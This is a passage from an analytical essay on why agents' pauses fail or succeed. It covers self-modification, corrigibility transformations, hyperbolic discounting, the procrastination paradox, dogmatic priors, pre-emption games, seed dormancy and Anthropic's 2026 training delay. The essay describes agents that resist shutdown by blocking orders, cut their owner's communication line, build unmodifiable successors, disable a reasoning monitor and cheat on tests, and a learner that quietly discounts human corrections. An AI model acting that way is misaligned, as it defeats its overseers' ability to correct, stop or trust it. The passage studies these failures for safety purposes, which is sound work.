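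The ignorant agent is careless about changing its own code because it assumes it will keep following its present plan whatever changes it makes. Two plans that differ only in a self-modification therefore look equally good to it. It might erase the restart instruction to free some storage and still expect to wake on time.

Only the realistic agent can safely be left able to change its own code. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal by its original goal, every later policy it gives itself will also act optimally by that goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent would not change its goal or discount rate if it modified itself only for a strict improvement. The newer proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

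However, the proof covers the prover's goal but not its pause. The pause is part of the policy, and a realistic agent will drop it as soon as a policy without it serves the goal better, as the prover did after a year.

A realistic agent also has a reason to cancel some kinds of pause. Suppose the prover pauses its growth to reflect, and each new conclusion overwrites its goal. The prover will count each change as a loss by its present goal, so it will want to stop reflecting. Everitt and colleagues note this problem for systems that learn their values. To avoid it, the prover needs a fixed goal that already refers to what it would conclude, so that reflecting clarifies the goal instead of replacing it.

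### A pause valued for its own sake

A designer could make the pause firmer by writing it into the agent's goal. If sleeping through the full ten years earned the prover a bonus worth 5 today, the sentry's bad news would not wake it, because sleeping on would be worth 17.5 plus 5, which is more than the 18 it would get from waking. A realistic agent would protect this part of its goal as carefully as the rest.

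The bonus would also keep the prover asleep when it should wake. For example, it would sleep through a flood that destroyed some of its machines if waking would save less than 5. A larger bonus would make the prover less likely to break the pause but give it more reason to stop anyone from disturbing it. Before going to sleep, it might hide its machines or cut the line its owner could use to call it. If the goal required only that the prover itself stay asleep, it could also build another program to grow in its place.

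### Goals that accept later changes

The owner would probably prefer a prover that keeps to its pause but lets the owner lengthen, shorten or cancel it. Simple rewards do not achieve this. In an example from *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026), an agent must cross a tile where it may receive an order to shut down, and a nearby button blocks such orders. If its designers penalise refusing an order, the agent detours to press the button before crossing, and if they reward obeying, it keeps going back over the tile until an order arrives.

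Hudson's solution begins by letting the agent refuse any change to its goal at no cost. It then has no reason to pay for a detour to the button. The next step is to reward each act by the formula

**R = Q(act, refusing changes) + b, if the agent accepts changes**

where b is a small bonus and Q is the value that the original goal would expect from the act if the agent refused all changes. The agent tries to maximise only the reward for its present step. It still acts sensibly over the long run because Q already contains a long-run forecast.

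Suppose that going straight to the target is worth 10 to an agent that refuses orders and 6 to one that obeys them, and that going by way of the button is worth 9. Under the original goal, the agent does best by going straight and refusing. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and obeying is worth 10.1, going straight and refusing is worth 10, and going by way of the button is worth at most 9.1, so the agent now goes straight and obeys.

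Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that places no value on which goal the agent has, and that the agent performs as well as before until someone first requests a change. One assumption is that the same act has the same results whatever goal the agent has. Unlike the off-switch game, the method does not require the agent to be uncertain about what people want.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they meant to cheat. Models that knew how to disable the monitor did so 73% of the time under the ordinary goal and 1% under the transformed one. They still cheated about 92% of the time, but the transformation is meant only to make an agent accept being stopped.

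Even with this method, a sleeping agent could block its owner's changes in order to save power. Hudson warns that an agent may block changes as a side effect of something else. If the prover could save power by switching off the receiver for its owner's orders, the saving would raise Q, so the prover would do better on the transformed goal by switching it off. The owner would have to power the receiver separately, or make switching it off lower Q by more than the saving raised it.

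The prover might also hand its work to a successor that accepts no changes. Hudson adds a penalty to the transformation for creating such agents, but the designers must already know which acts create them.

### What a century in storage can change

The agent made the changes discussed so far on purpose. Storage can also change it by accident, and the theorem about realistic agents does not cover that. The file that contains the agent's goals can decay, although the goals will not drift as a person's do over a lifetime, because a program cannot learn while nobody is running it.

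Suppose each stored copy of the prover has a 1% chance of damage per year. A single copy then has a 63% chance of damage within a century. Storing three copies and using the majority version is slightly worse without maintenance, because there is a 70% chance that at least two will be damaged. If a process compares the copies every year and repairs any that differs from the other two, the risk over the century falls to about 3%. If each copy also has a checksum, a short number that reveals whether a file has changed, one intact copy is enough to repair the others, and the risk falls to about one in 10,000. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so it would be unwise to keep them all in one building.

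Damage to the goal can be harder to notice than damage that stops the program from running. A single altered symbol, like the programmer's sign error in Carey's example, could leave the prover as capable as ever but working towards the wrong goal. A realistic agent would then defend the damaged goal, since that is the goal it has when it wakes. The prover should therefore check its goal against the checksums before it does anything else.

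A goal can lose its meaning during a pause even if it is stored undamaged. If the prover's goal is to prove whatever its owner finds important, it may wake to find that the owner died sixty years ago. A stored explanation of the goal's purpose would help it more than another exact copy of the goal.

### Who guards the sleeper

Checking and repairing copies for a century requires a guardian, which is a sentry that can also change what it watches over. The guardian could end the pause too early, fail to end it, or alter the prover while making repairs, so the prover has to trust the guardian much as it would have to trust a successor.

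A guardian that only compares files, keeps time and sends a wake signal can be short enough for the prover to check line by line, and it never has to change. The prover avoids the Löbian obstacle because it doesn't need a general guarantee about everything such a guardian might conclude.

A guardian that has to deal with burglars, lawsuits and new kinds of hardware must be able to learn, which means it can also drift. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that self-modifying systems can remain competent while losing the ability to learn from correction. They describe a learner that takes in both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually edits its own learning rule to give corrections less and less weight. It keeps getting better at its task, and ordinary tests of its behaviour don't detect the change. Wang and colleagues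 propose reserving some of the system's capacity for later correction and regularly testing whether corrections still change its behaviour.

The prover could run such tests only when awake. It might wake every ten years, give the guardian an unfamiliar correction, and restore the guardian from a clean copy if it doesn't respond. This works only if the guardian wakes the prover. A guardian that had found its own uses for the prover's machines could let the prover sleep, and the prover wouldn't notice. The clock and the wake signal should therefore be separate from the guardian that learns, and the guardian should be unable to alter them.

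### A reward that keeps growing

A pause can also last forever without any damage or betrayal. The philosopher John Pollock imagined an immortal person with a bottle of wine that improves every day. The wine would always be better if the owner waited another day, so the owner never drinks it.

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives a numerical example. An agent receives nothing until it acts, and if it first acts at step k, it receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k. Acting at step 2 earns 1/2, acting at step 10 earns 9/10, and waiting longer brings the reward as close to 1 as the agent likes. An agent that does not discount future rewards and will live for m steps should wait until step m to act. If it expects to live forever, it never acts and gets nothing.

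Discounting solves the problem in this case. With a multiplier of M per step, waiting another step is worthwhile only while k is less than 1/√(1 − M). At the theorem prover's usual discount rate and hazard, M is about 0.985, so the prover should act at step 9.

Discounting won't make an agent end its pause if the reward for waiting always grows faster than the agent discounts it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step, which an agent never taps if it believes it has endless time. Casper lists this among several weaknesses that could persist even in a highly intelligent system. No supply of energy or computing power can double forever, so a real agent would be in this position only if it wrongly expected the growth to continue.

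Heavier discounting would make the agent act sooner, but it would also make the agent give less weight to distant results. Hutter notes that an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 cannot plan much more than 10 to 20 steps ahead. The theorem prover gives half of its total weight to the next 46 years, so its discounting is already an odd basis for planning a century of hibernation.

A designer could instead tell the agent to accept a result that is good enough. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* says that people often don't want a system to delay a good output much for a marginal gain. In Hutter's example, the agent could settle for 99% of the highest reward and act at step 100. This does not work for the reservoir because its value has no upper limit.

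### Always about to start

An agent can also postpone an act because it gives too much weight to the present. *Rational procrastination* describes Professor Procrastinate, who has an important phone call to make but values present pleasure more than future pleasure. In the morning, the best plan is to play a computer game now and call in the afternoon. In the afternoon, by the same reasoning, the best plan is to play a little longer.

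Discounting by a fixed percentage per period does not cause this. If the professor would rather call on Tuesday than on Wednesday, he will prefer Tuesday whenever he considers the question. Economists call such preferences time-consistent. Hyperbolic discounting, which some research suggests is closer to how people behave, gives a reward d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κd), where a larger κ means more impatience. The weight falls steeply at first and then levels off, so a one-step delay seems serious if it starts now but trivial if it starts later.

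In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues simulated an agent that could stay put and receive 4 at each step, or make six moves to reach a prize of 1,000. Over 200 steps, an agent that always moved would collect 33,000, and one that always stayed would collect 792. An agent with hyperbolic discounting (κ = 1.8) planned at every step to stay once more and then make the six moves, so it never moved and collected 792.

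The loop is easy to reproduce by hand with κ at 10. Setting off at once is worth 1,000/51, or 19.6. Staying for one step and then setting off is worth 4 + 1,000/61, or 20.4. So the agent stays, and at the next step it faces the same choice.

The simulation is weaker evidence about when this happens. Under the paper's formula and rewards, delaying the first move should be attractive only when κ is above about 8. Also, agents with κ above 1.8 were the patient ones in the simulation, but the formula makes them less patient. The program therefore may not have matched the formula.

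Lamont and colleagues found no such reversals in agents that discounted by a fixed percentage or by a power of the date. The agent that used a power of the date became more patient with age, taking small rewards for about 100 steps and then starting to collect the large ones.

An agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead can have the same problem. In Hutter's growing-reward example, an agent that considers only the current step and the next one always prefers to wait and act at the next step.

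The hyperbolic agent stays put because it believes it will move at the next step. *Language-based Games* (2013) gives the example of a smoker who sees no point in quitting today because they are sure they will quit tomorrow. An agent that predicted its own choices correctly would do better. With κ at 10, if it foresaw that it would keep stalling for all 200 steps, staying would be worth only about 6.3, the value of the small rewards, and it would set off at once. By its present standards, it would do better still if it could commit itself to setting off at the next step, as people do when they buy a year's gym membership to make themselves go.

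*Procrastination with variable present bias* (2016) calculates how much effort an agent can waste if it never foresees its own inconsistency. In the worst case, the ratio of the effort it spends to the effort the best plan requires can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If finishing never becomes harder than it was at the start, the ratio grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. If the agent also can't lose progress, the ratio usually stays below a fixed limit. An agent that keeps putting off its restart is therefore in less danger if its machines don't decay in the meantime.

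### Trusting the next version to act

An agent that reasons by proof and trusts its later selves completely may leave a task to them forever, even if its preferences are consistent. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem about this problem.

Suppose the theorem prover wakes once a year, with no end to the series of years, and has to double its machines exactly once. Doubling is worth the same in any year. Each year's version follows the rule "double now, unless you can prove that a later version will", and each trusts that whatever the next version proves is true. This year's version then reasons as follows:

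1. Next year's version will double unless it has proved that a later version will.
2. Whatever next year's version proves is true.
3. So the doubling will happen next year or later, whatever I do.
4. I therefore don't need to double now.

Every later version of the agent reasons the same way, so the doubling never happens. In any one year, nothing contradicts the belief that it will happen later.

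The theorem, by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, applies to any infinite series of theories that include ordinary arithmetic. If each theory proves that the next is sound, meaning that the next proves only truths, then none of them correctly describes the ordinary numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. They fit only a number system with extra numbers larger than all of these. In such a system the prover does double its machines, but the year in which it does so is one of the extra numbers, which no one could reach by counting.

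Fallenstein and Soares (2014) point out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that simply removing the trust brings back the Löbian obstacle. Researchers have looked for a middle ground between full trust and none. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein (2013) constructs a series of sound theories, each proving only that the next is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. A consistent theory can still prove something false about the future, so the second step of the argument no longer follows. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* replaces formal proof with "assertibility", or having a perfect rational justification, and gives up the general rule that whatever is assertible is true.

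A practical agent can more easily escape the trap of always leaving the task to its next version. If the series has a last year, the last version has no one to leave the task to and will do it. If each year of delay loses even a little, this year's version should double now, even if it is certain that next year's version would. The theorem prover has a yearly discount and hazard, so it would not fall into the trap.

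*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* offers another remedy for a similar puzzle about someone who never washes the dishes. The person should assume that they will never do anything they don't do now. This gets the dishes washed, but an agent that always reasoned this way could never pause. The rule would work better if it applied only once the wake condition is met. From then on, the prover should treat each chance to restart as its last.

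### A belief that the agent never tests

An agent may also stay asleep because it thinks waking would be a disaster. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how such a belief can stop an agent from ever gathering evidence against it. The agent in the paper, AIXI, is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run exactly. It gives some probability to every environment that a program could simulate, updates those probabilities as it observes, and chooses whatever maximises its expected discounted reward, with each reward between 0 and 1.

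Take any policy that a computer could carry out, such as "stay asleep". Now add a hypothesis under which the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, and gives it zero reward forever if it ever does anything else. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell, and they call starting beliefs that give the hypothesis enough weight a dogmatic prior. In their construction, the hypothesis has a probability of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number. Deviating from the policy is then worth at most

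**ε/(1 + ε)**

because the agent gets something only if the hypothesis is false, and then at most 1. If the policy itself promises more than ε, the agent will follow it.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the prover expects an average reward of 0.05 from staying asleep. It thinks waking is worth less than 0.01, so it stays asleep, even if waking would in fact earn 0.9. Nothing it observes while asleep can change this belief, because the hypothesis predicts exactly the same observations as the prover's other beliefs do. The hypothesis therefore stays at 99% probability for as long as the prover obeys. Reports of other programs that woke safely would not help, because the hypothesis is only about what happens to this prover.

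*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that, despite this belief, an agent will abandon its policy if it expects very little reward from it, because it then has little to lose. The agent would therefore not keep a pause from which it expected no reward.

Leike and Hutter regard this prior as unnatural, and nobody would choose this exact prior by accident. A milder version seems quite possible, for example in a program trained to regard any early restart as catastrophic. Making the agent sometimes try acts that look bad could correct the prior, but Leike and Hutter note that a method known to overcome such priors takes exploratory acts that the agent itself considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If waking early really were catastrophic, testing it would be the worst thing the prover could do, so it is safer for the designers to correct the prior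 before the prover goes to sleep.

They could also write the restart date into the policy. If the policy is "sleep until the date, then work", waking on the date is not a deviation, so the dogmatic prover will wake exactly on time, but it will never wake early, whatever happens.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

The right remedy for a pause that fails to end depends on the cause. An alarm helps only an agent that would end the pause if it knew the time, and is little use if the agent wants to stay paused.

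| Why the pause never ends | Discounting | Deadline | Binding commitment | External alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward keeps growing | Works if it outweighs the growth | Works if the agent can't move it | Works, but no date is best | The agent goes back to sleep |
| The agent overweights the present | Works at a fixed percentage | Works if the agent can't move it | Works, and the agent may want it | Only a reminder |
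| Each version trusts the next | Works, however slight | Works | Works | No help, since each version is awake |
| The agent thinks waking is ruinous | Rarely helps | Works if it is part of the policy | Works if others impose it | It wakes but may still do nothing |
| The clock or wake rule breaks | No help | No help | No help | Works |

A deadline in the agent's own code is weak protection if the reward keeps growing while the agent waits. An agent that would rather act at step 101 than at step 100 will edit the deadline when it gets there. It would not bind itself beforehand either, because whatever the date, it would prefer to commit to the day after. Somebody else has to choose the date and prevent the agent from changing it. The hyperbolic agent, by contrast, wants its next self to act, so it would accept a binding commitment if it realised that it needed one.

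Discounting does not help with a pause that ends too early, since impatience is one reason to end it. The owner could lock the machines until a fixed date, but the prover could not then respond to news. In the example with the sentry's report, the loss would be small, because sleeping on was worth 17.5 and waking was worth 18. If the sentry had instead reported that the machines would fail within five years, the prover would lose everything because of the lock.

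The prover and its owner could agree on two dates. Before the first, the prover could wake only with the owner's consent, which would protect the pause against the prover's changes of mind but leave a way out in an emergency. A clock that neither the prover nor its guardian could alter would wake it on the second date, whether or not the owner was still there. For the prover to start work once awake, its goal must also give it a reason to act that day rather than the next.

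## Whether a pause survives rivals

A fixed date and a tamper-proof clock keep the theorem prover from undermining its own pause, but a rival could still take the spare machines while the prover sleeps. So far, rivals have appeared in the waiting formula only as part of the hazard, h. That effect alone can make a long sleep very hard to justify. If rivals raise the prover's yearly hazard from 0.5% to 5%, its multiplier over a century falls from 0.22 to about 0.002, and waking would have to be worth more than 460 times as much as doubling today.

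But a rival, unlike the weather, chooses when to act, based partly on what it expects the prover to do.

### When the rival can choose too

In the earlier example of an expansion worth either 150 or 70, expanding now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 22.5(1 − h), where h is the chance of losing the opportunity to a rival. The agent should therefore wait unless h is above about 56%.

Now suppose the rival has the same information and the same choice. Only one of them can have the expansion. If both try for it at the same time, each has an even chance of getting it, and there is no penalty for the loser. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to the agent.

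| | Rival waits | Rival expands now |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits | 11.25 | 0 |
| Agent expands now | 10 | 5 |

If both wait, neither gains by breaking the pause, since waiting yields 11.25 and breaking it yields 10. Neither gains by holding back alone if both rush, so both outcomes are stable. The agent should therefore wait only if it thinks the chance that the rival will expand now is below 20%. This limit is much lower than 56% because the agent now has to share whatever it waits for.

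A third agent makes the pause unstable. If all three wait, each can expect a third of 22.5, or 7.5, while an agent that expands before the others gets 10. Each does better by expanding, whatever the others do, so all three expand and get about 3.3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off.

### Pre-emption

Pre-emption means acting early so that a rival does not take the opportunity first. Without rivals, an agent in the base case of the threshold rule waits until an expansion that costs 100 is worth 200. If an equally capable rival might take it at 199, the agent should take it at 198, but then the rival should take it at 197. The same reasoning lowers the threshold to 100, where expanding gains nothing. If the expansion is worth 100 today, the option to wait is worth 25 to an agent without rivals, and competition reduces that value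 to zero.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied a less extreme case, in which the second firm can still adopt the technology but earns less from it. The technology gets cheaper over time, so both firms have a reason to delay. Steg (2015), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, explains the model by comparing the value of leading with the value of following at each date. At first both firms do best to wait. In a later phase, the leader would do better than the follower, so each firm tries to adopt first.

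With two firms, the leader adopts when leading and following are worth the same. Before then it would rather follow, and if it waited any longer the other firm would adopt first. Moving so early uses up the leader's whole advantage, so it ends up no better off than the follower. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalisation, and show that it does not generally hold with more than two firms. They also find that if there is little to gain from pre-emption, both firms can wait and adopt late.

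Competition has a similar effect when firms can add capacity a little at a time. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, finds that competition drastically reduces the value of waiting, so that firms invest when they expect to gain almost nothing. Suppose a 1% fall in price raises sales by 1.5%. In Grenadier's model, a single firm then adds a unit of capacity only when the unit is worth three times its cost. With two firms, the threshold falls to 1.5 times the cost, and with ten, to about 1.07 times. The single firm waits that long because new capacity lowers the price of everything else it sells. An agent like the prover doesn't sell its theorems, so these figures are a poor guide to what it would do.

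Grenadier's firms also follow fixed plans and never react to each other. Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, lets them react and finds that if two firms both invest whenever the price passes a fixed level, they fall into a "preemption trap" and neither makes any profit. But if each firm would respond to extra investment by the other by investing more itself, neither gains by investing early, and both keep some of the value of waiting.

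If a hibernating agent's only wake condition is a date, a rival that knows the date can expand without fear of a response. An agent whose sentry would wake it as soon as a rival expanded is more likely to be left alone, provided that the rival knows about the sentry and cannot finish expanding before the agent responds.

### Races that nobody wants to start

Fear of a rival can also make a pause longer. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) considers two firms that want the same patent, whose value changes unpredictably. Each firm can pay a fixed cost to start research, which succeeds at a random time. The first to succeed gets the patent and the other gets nothing.

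Starting first gives a firm a lead, but it also gives the other firm a reason to hurry, since the patent may soon be gone. Both firms may therefore hold back for fear of setting off the race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay together at a moderate pace until one tries to break away near the end.

The table shows the model's results for two races, assuming an interest rate of 4% and a patent value with no upward or downward trend. In the fast race, research succeeds at a rate of 20% a year and the patent's value has a volatility of 20%. In the slow race, the success rate is 1% a year and the volatility is 40%. Each entry is the value the patent must reach before research starts, as a multiple of the cost of research.

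| | Fast race | Slow race |
|---|---|---|
| One firm without a rival | 2.4 | 18.7 |
| Two firms, one of which pre-empts | 1.3 for the leader, 2.9 for the follower | 14.0 for the leader, 19.8 for the follower |
| Two firms that wait together | Not stable | 22.4 |

In the fast race, the leader starts research when the patent is worth about half the value at which a firm without a rival would start. At that point, each firm's prospects are worth about 1% of the cost of research, compared with 28% for a firm on its own. In the slow race, both firms can wait, and when they do, they wait longer than a single firm would. An early start is still possible if each expects the other to start early, but it leaves both worse off.

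Weeds finds that waiting together is more likely when the patent's value is volatile, research is slow and the discount rate is high. Even then, the firms do worse than if they cooperated fully, in which case they would start one project fairly early and hold the other back until the patent was worth much more.

The prover and a rival could wait in the same way if being first gave only a small or temporary advantage. If the first to double could use its extra machines to keep the other small forever, the fast race would be a better guide to how they would act.

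An agent can sometimes do better by letting a rival expand first. Suppose two agents could both expand, and neither can learn what expansion is worth until one of them tries it. In the 150/70 example, going first is worth 10, while watching the rival go first and then deciding is worth 22.5. Each agent would then prefer the other to go first, and both may wait too long.

### Rivals that differ

Pre-emption reduces the value of waiting most when rivals are alike. Novy-Marx (2007), in *An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, finds that when competing firms differ, waiting keeps significant value, so they delay investment and turn down some projects that would be profitable on average.

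A prover can wait longer when expanding would cost its rival more. Suppose the prover's expansion costs 100 and it would like to wait until the expansion is worth 200, but the same expansion would cost its rival 180. The rival gains nothing by moving until the value passes 180, so the prover can safely wait until just before then. If the expansion is worth 100 today, this policy is worth about 24.7, compared with 25 if there were no rival. If the rival's cost were 120, waiting until just before the value reached 120 would be worth only about 13.9. Steg's earlier paper proves more generally that two firms start trying to pre-empt each other only when the weaker one would gain by going first.

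An agent can therefore pause for about as long as the next most capable agent would need to become a threat. This may be a very long time for an agent with no serious rivals, but its lead shrinks while it hibernates. If the prover has ten times as many machines as its nearest rival, and the rival doubles its number of machines every decade, the rival catches up in about 33 years.

### The hundredth agent

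All these models assume that agents choose well, but the agents that shape the future may have chosen badly or made an uncommon choice. Suppose that 99 of 100 equal agents hibernate for a century and the hundredth doubles its machines every decade. After about 66 years, it has as many machines as the others combined. When the others wake, it has 91% of all the machines.

A good argument for pausing would prevent this only if it convinced nearly every agent. If each of 100 agents has an independent 1% chance of rejecting the argument, there is a 63% chance that at least one will grow. With 1,000 agents, it is almost certain. Salib's argument that most AI systems would refuse to build a more capable successor has the same weakness, since one exception might be enough.

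Hanson applied this kind of reasoning to space colonisation in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He wanted to predict how colonists would behave without guessing what advanced civilisations want. If nothing can travel faster than light, the colonists at the frontier will be the descendants of whoever spread fastest. Selection then determines how long they stay at each stop, how many ships they send on and how fast the ships fly.

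This selection can be strong. Suppose that stops are ten light years apart and that ships travel at half the speed of light. Colonists who spend ten years at each stop take 30 years to advance ten light years, while colonists who spend a century at each stop take 120. After 12,000 years, the first group has travelled 4,000 light years and the second only 1,000, so everyone at the frontier comes from the first group.

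This argument predicts who will control the most resources, but it does not show that the agents who paused were wrong to do so. If the prover only wants important theorems proved, no matter who proves them, it may lose little when the hundredth agent takes over, as long as that agent is interested in mathematics. But it loses nearly everything if that agent has no use for theorems, and it should have included this danger in h before it hibernated.

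The growing agent also has to survive its own growth. If each doubling carries the prover's 10% risk of failure, an agent has only a 35% chance of getting through ten of them. A single reckless agent would therefore probably fail, and the sleepers would inherit whatever it had not used. But if ten agents grew this way, the chance that at least one would succeed would be almost 99%.

### Why some seeds stay in the ground

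Living things have competed for billions of years, and many still spend long periods dormant. Some desert plants live for less than a year, but their seeds can survive in the soil for several years. Even when it rains, only some of the seeds germinate. A plant whose seeds all germinated at once would seem to have an advantage, much like the hundredth agent.

The biologist Dan Cohen explained why it may not in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966). Suppose a good year has probability p, and each seed that germinates in a good year produces Y new seeds. In a bad year, every seed that germinates dies without producing any. A dormant seed survives each year with probability s. If a fraction g of the seeds germinates each year, the number of seeds is multiplied by

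**(1 − g)s + gY** in a good year and **(1 − g)s** in a bad one.

Growth compounds from year to year, so over a long period the most successful plants are those with the highest average logarithm of this multiplier. Setting the derivative with respect to g equal to zero gives the best fraction:

**g = p − (1 − p)s/(Y − s)**

If half of all years are good, Y is 10 and s is 0.9, the best fraction of seeds to germinate is about 45%. The number of seeds then multiplies by about 5.0 in a good year and 0.49 in a bad one, so over the long run the population grows by about 57% a year. If no seeds germinated, it would shrink by 10% a year. If all of them germinated, it would die out in the first bad year.

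The best fraction of seeds to germinate is never more than p, however large the yield. It falls if dormant seeds survive better or the yield is smaller, and no seeds should germinate if pY is less than s.

Cohen's plants do not maximise the expected number of seeds. If they did, all the seeds would germinate, which would multiply their number by 5 a year on average, compared with about 2.7 under the best fraction. But nearly all of that average comes from very rare runs of good years. The chance of 20 good years in a row is about one in a million, and in every other case the plants whose seeds all germinate are extinct by then. Selection over many generations can therefore favour more caution than maximising the expected number of seeds would require.

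The benefit of dormancy also depends on the seeds sharing the same weather. If each seed's luck were independent, about half would succeed every year, and the plant would do best to let them all germinate. Partial dormancy therefore makes sense for the prover only if the danger would strike all its active machines at once and spare those in storage. A fault in its expanded code might do this, but a burglar would probably target the stored machines instead.

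Cohen left out competition between plants. The ecologist Stephen Ellner added it in *ESS germination strategies in randomly varying environments* (1985). An ESS, or evolutionarily stable strategy, is one that no rival strategy can displace once nearly the whole population has adopted it. With competition, a seed's prospects depend on how many others germinate.

Suppose a good year always produces the same total number of new seeds, however many germinate, and the plants that germinated share that total equally. With p and s as before, the stable germination fraction is about 27%, lower than the 45% from Cohen's formula. In a good year the ground is crowded, so a seed loses less by staying dormant. After several bad years few seeds are left, so each one that germinates when the rain returns produces many new seeds. A strain whose seeds all germinated would spread quickly in good years but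 disappear in the first bad one.

So competition can favour dormancy as well as work against it. But in the plant model, the plants that do best in a good year cannot take the soil permanently or dig up other plants' seeds. A rival that grew while another agent was paused might permanently take resources and destroy what the paused agent had stored. The plants also never stop completely, since some seeds germinate every year. The prover could similarly run half of its machines and store the rest, which would let it respond to rivals and still have a reserve.

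### Guarding a pause and checking on others

An agent that wants to hibernate among rivals can give up some of its expected gain for protection. Suppose that in the 150/70 example there is a 60% chance that a rival will take the opportunity. Waiting is then worth 9 and expanding now is worth 10, so the agent should expand now. If a guard could reduce the chance to 20%, waiting would be worth 18, and the agent should be willing to give up as much as 8 (18 minus 10) for the guard.

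Sandberg and colleagues' sleeping civilisations rely on guards of this kind, and on having taken control of their surroundings before sleeping. A guard is most useful early on. In the example with 100 agents, after ten years the growing agent has only two machines for every 99 the sleepers have, so they could easily stop it if something woke them, but after 70 years it would have more machines than they do.

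Rivals can also agree to pause together, but each needs to know whether the others are keeping the agreement. In the game with three agents, each gets 7.5 if all of them wait, and one that cheats successfully gets 10. Suppose the others discover the cheating in time with probability d, and respond by trying for the expansion themselves. The cheat then has a one-in-three chance of getting it, which is worth about 3.3. Cheating is therefore worth 10 − 6.7d on average, so waiting is better if d is more than 37.5%, even without further punishment.

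Larger groups need much better inspections. With ten agents, each gets only 2.25 by waiting, and the chance of catching a cheat in time must be more than 86%. This also assumes that somebody is awake to inspect and that the others can respond quickly. Hibernation may be easier to verify than a growth pause, because an idle computer uses very little power. But an inspector would also need to know that the agent had no other machines.

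### Anthropic's six-week delay

AI developers face a similar problem, although they are deciding whether to pause work on a product, not their own growth. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company wants time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

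*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week pause a very substantial delay. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic could therefore probably pause for six weeks without falling far behind, but not for several years.

The delay has probably slowed Anthropic by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggesting that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic has put off one training run but not stopped its research, and better methods can presumably make up much of the lost time. For an agent, the equivalent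 would be a partial growth pause, far from hibernation. The delay is weak evidence that a pause can survive competition, because the company gave up so little of its lead.

A shorter delay can achieve more if a company repeats it. Amodei also said that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop others. If the company kept this up as AI took over more of its research, Lifland's group estimates that the waits would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waiting 60 to 90 days each time would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide ranges.

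Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in the same terms as the game with three agents. Earlier that year, Anthropic had said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he doubted Anthropic's statement was a genuine call to slow down.

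The means of checking whether rivals have paused are still missing. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asking the American government to support an international effort to develop those means. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing.

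Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long a slowdown would have to last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants companies to slow down enough to develop AI safely, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks getting the risks that low would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown by American companies alone would not be enough.

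Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. He would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

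## What this means for AI systems that plan under uncertainty

An AI company can spend weeks deciding whether to pause. The agents it sells, which edit files, send email and manage databases, face a smaller version of that decision many times an hour. An agent that can only continue or shut down will often decide badly, because how it should wait depends on what it is unsure about.

If the agent has the facts but hasn't worked out what follows from them, it should think longer. If it will soon be able to observe the answer, it should keep watching. If it can test the action somewhere harmless, it should do so. If someone else knows the answer or has the right to decide, it should ask. If none of these would help in time, it should stop in a way that does no damage. The agent can compare these options only if it treats each one as an action with its own drawbacks and chance of preventing a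 mistake.

### One change to a database

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's database, and the disk is filling up. The agent has written a change that would free some space. The change has a 95% chance of working, which has a utility of 10, and a 5% chance of corrupting the company's records, which has a utility of −400.

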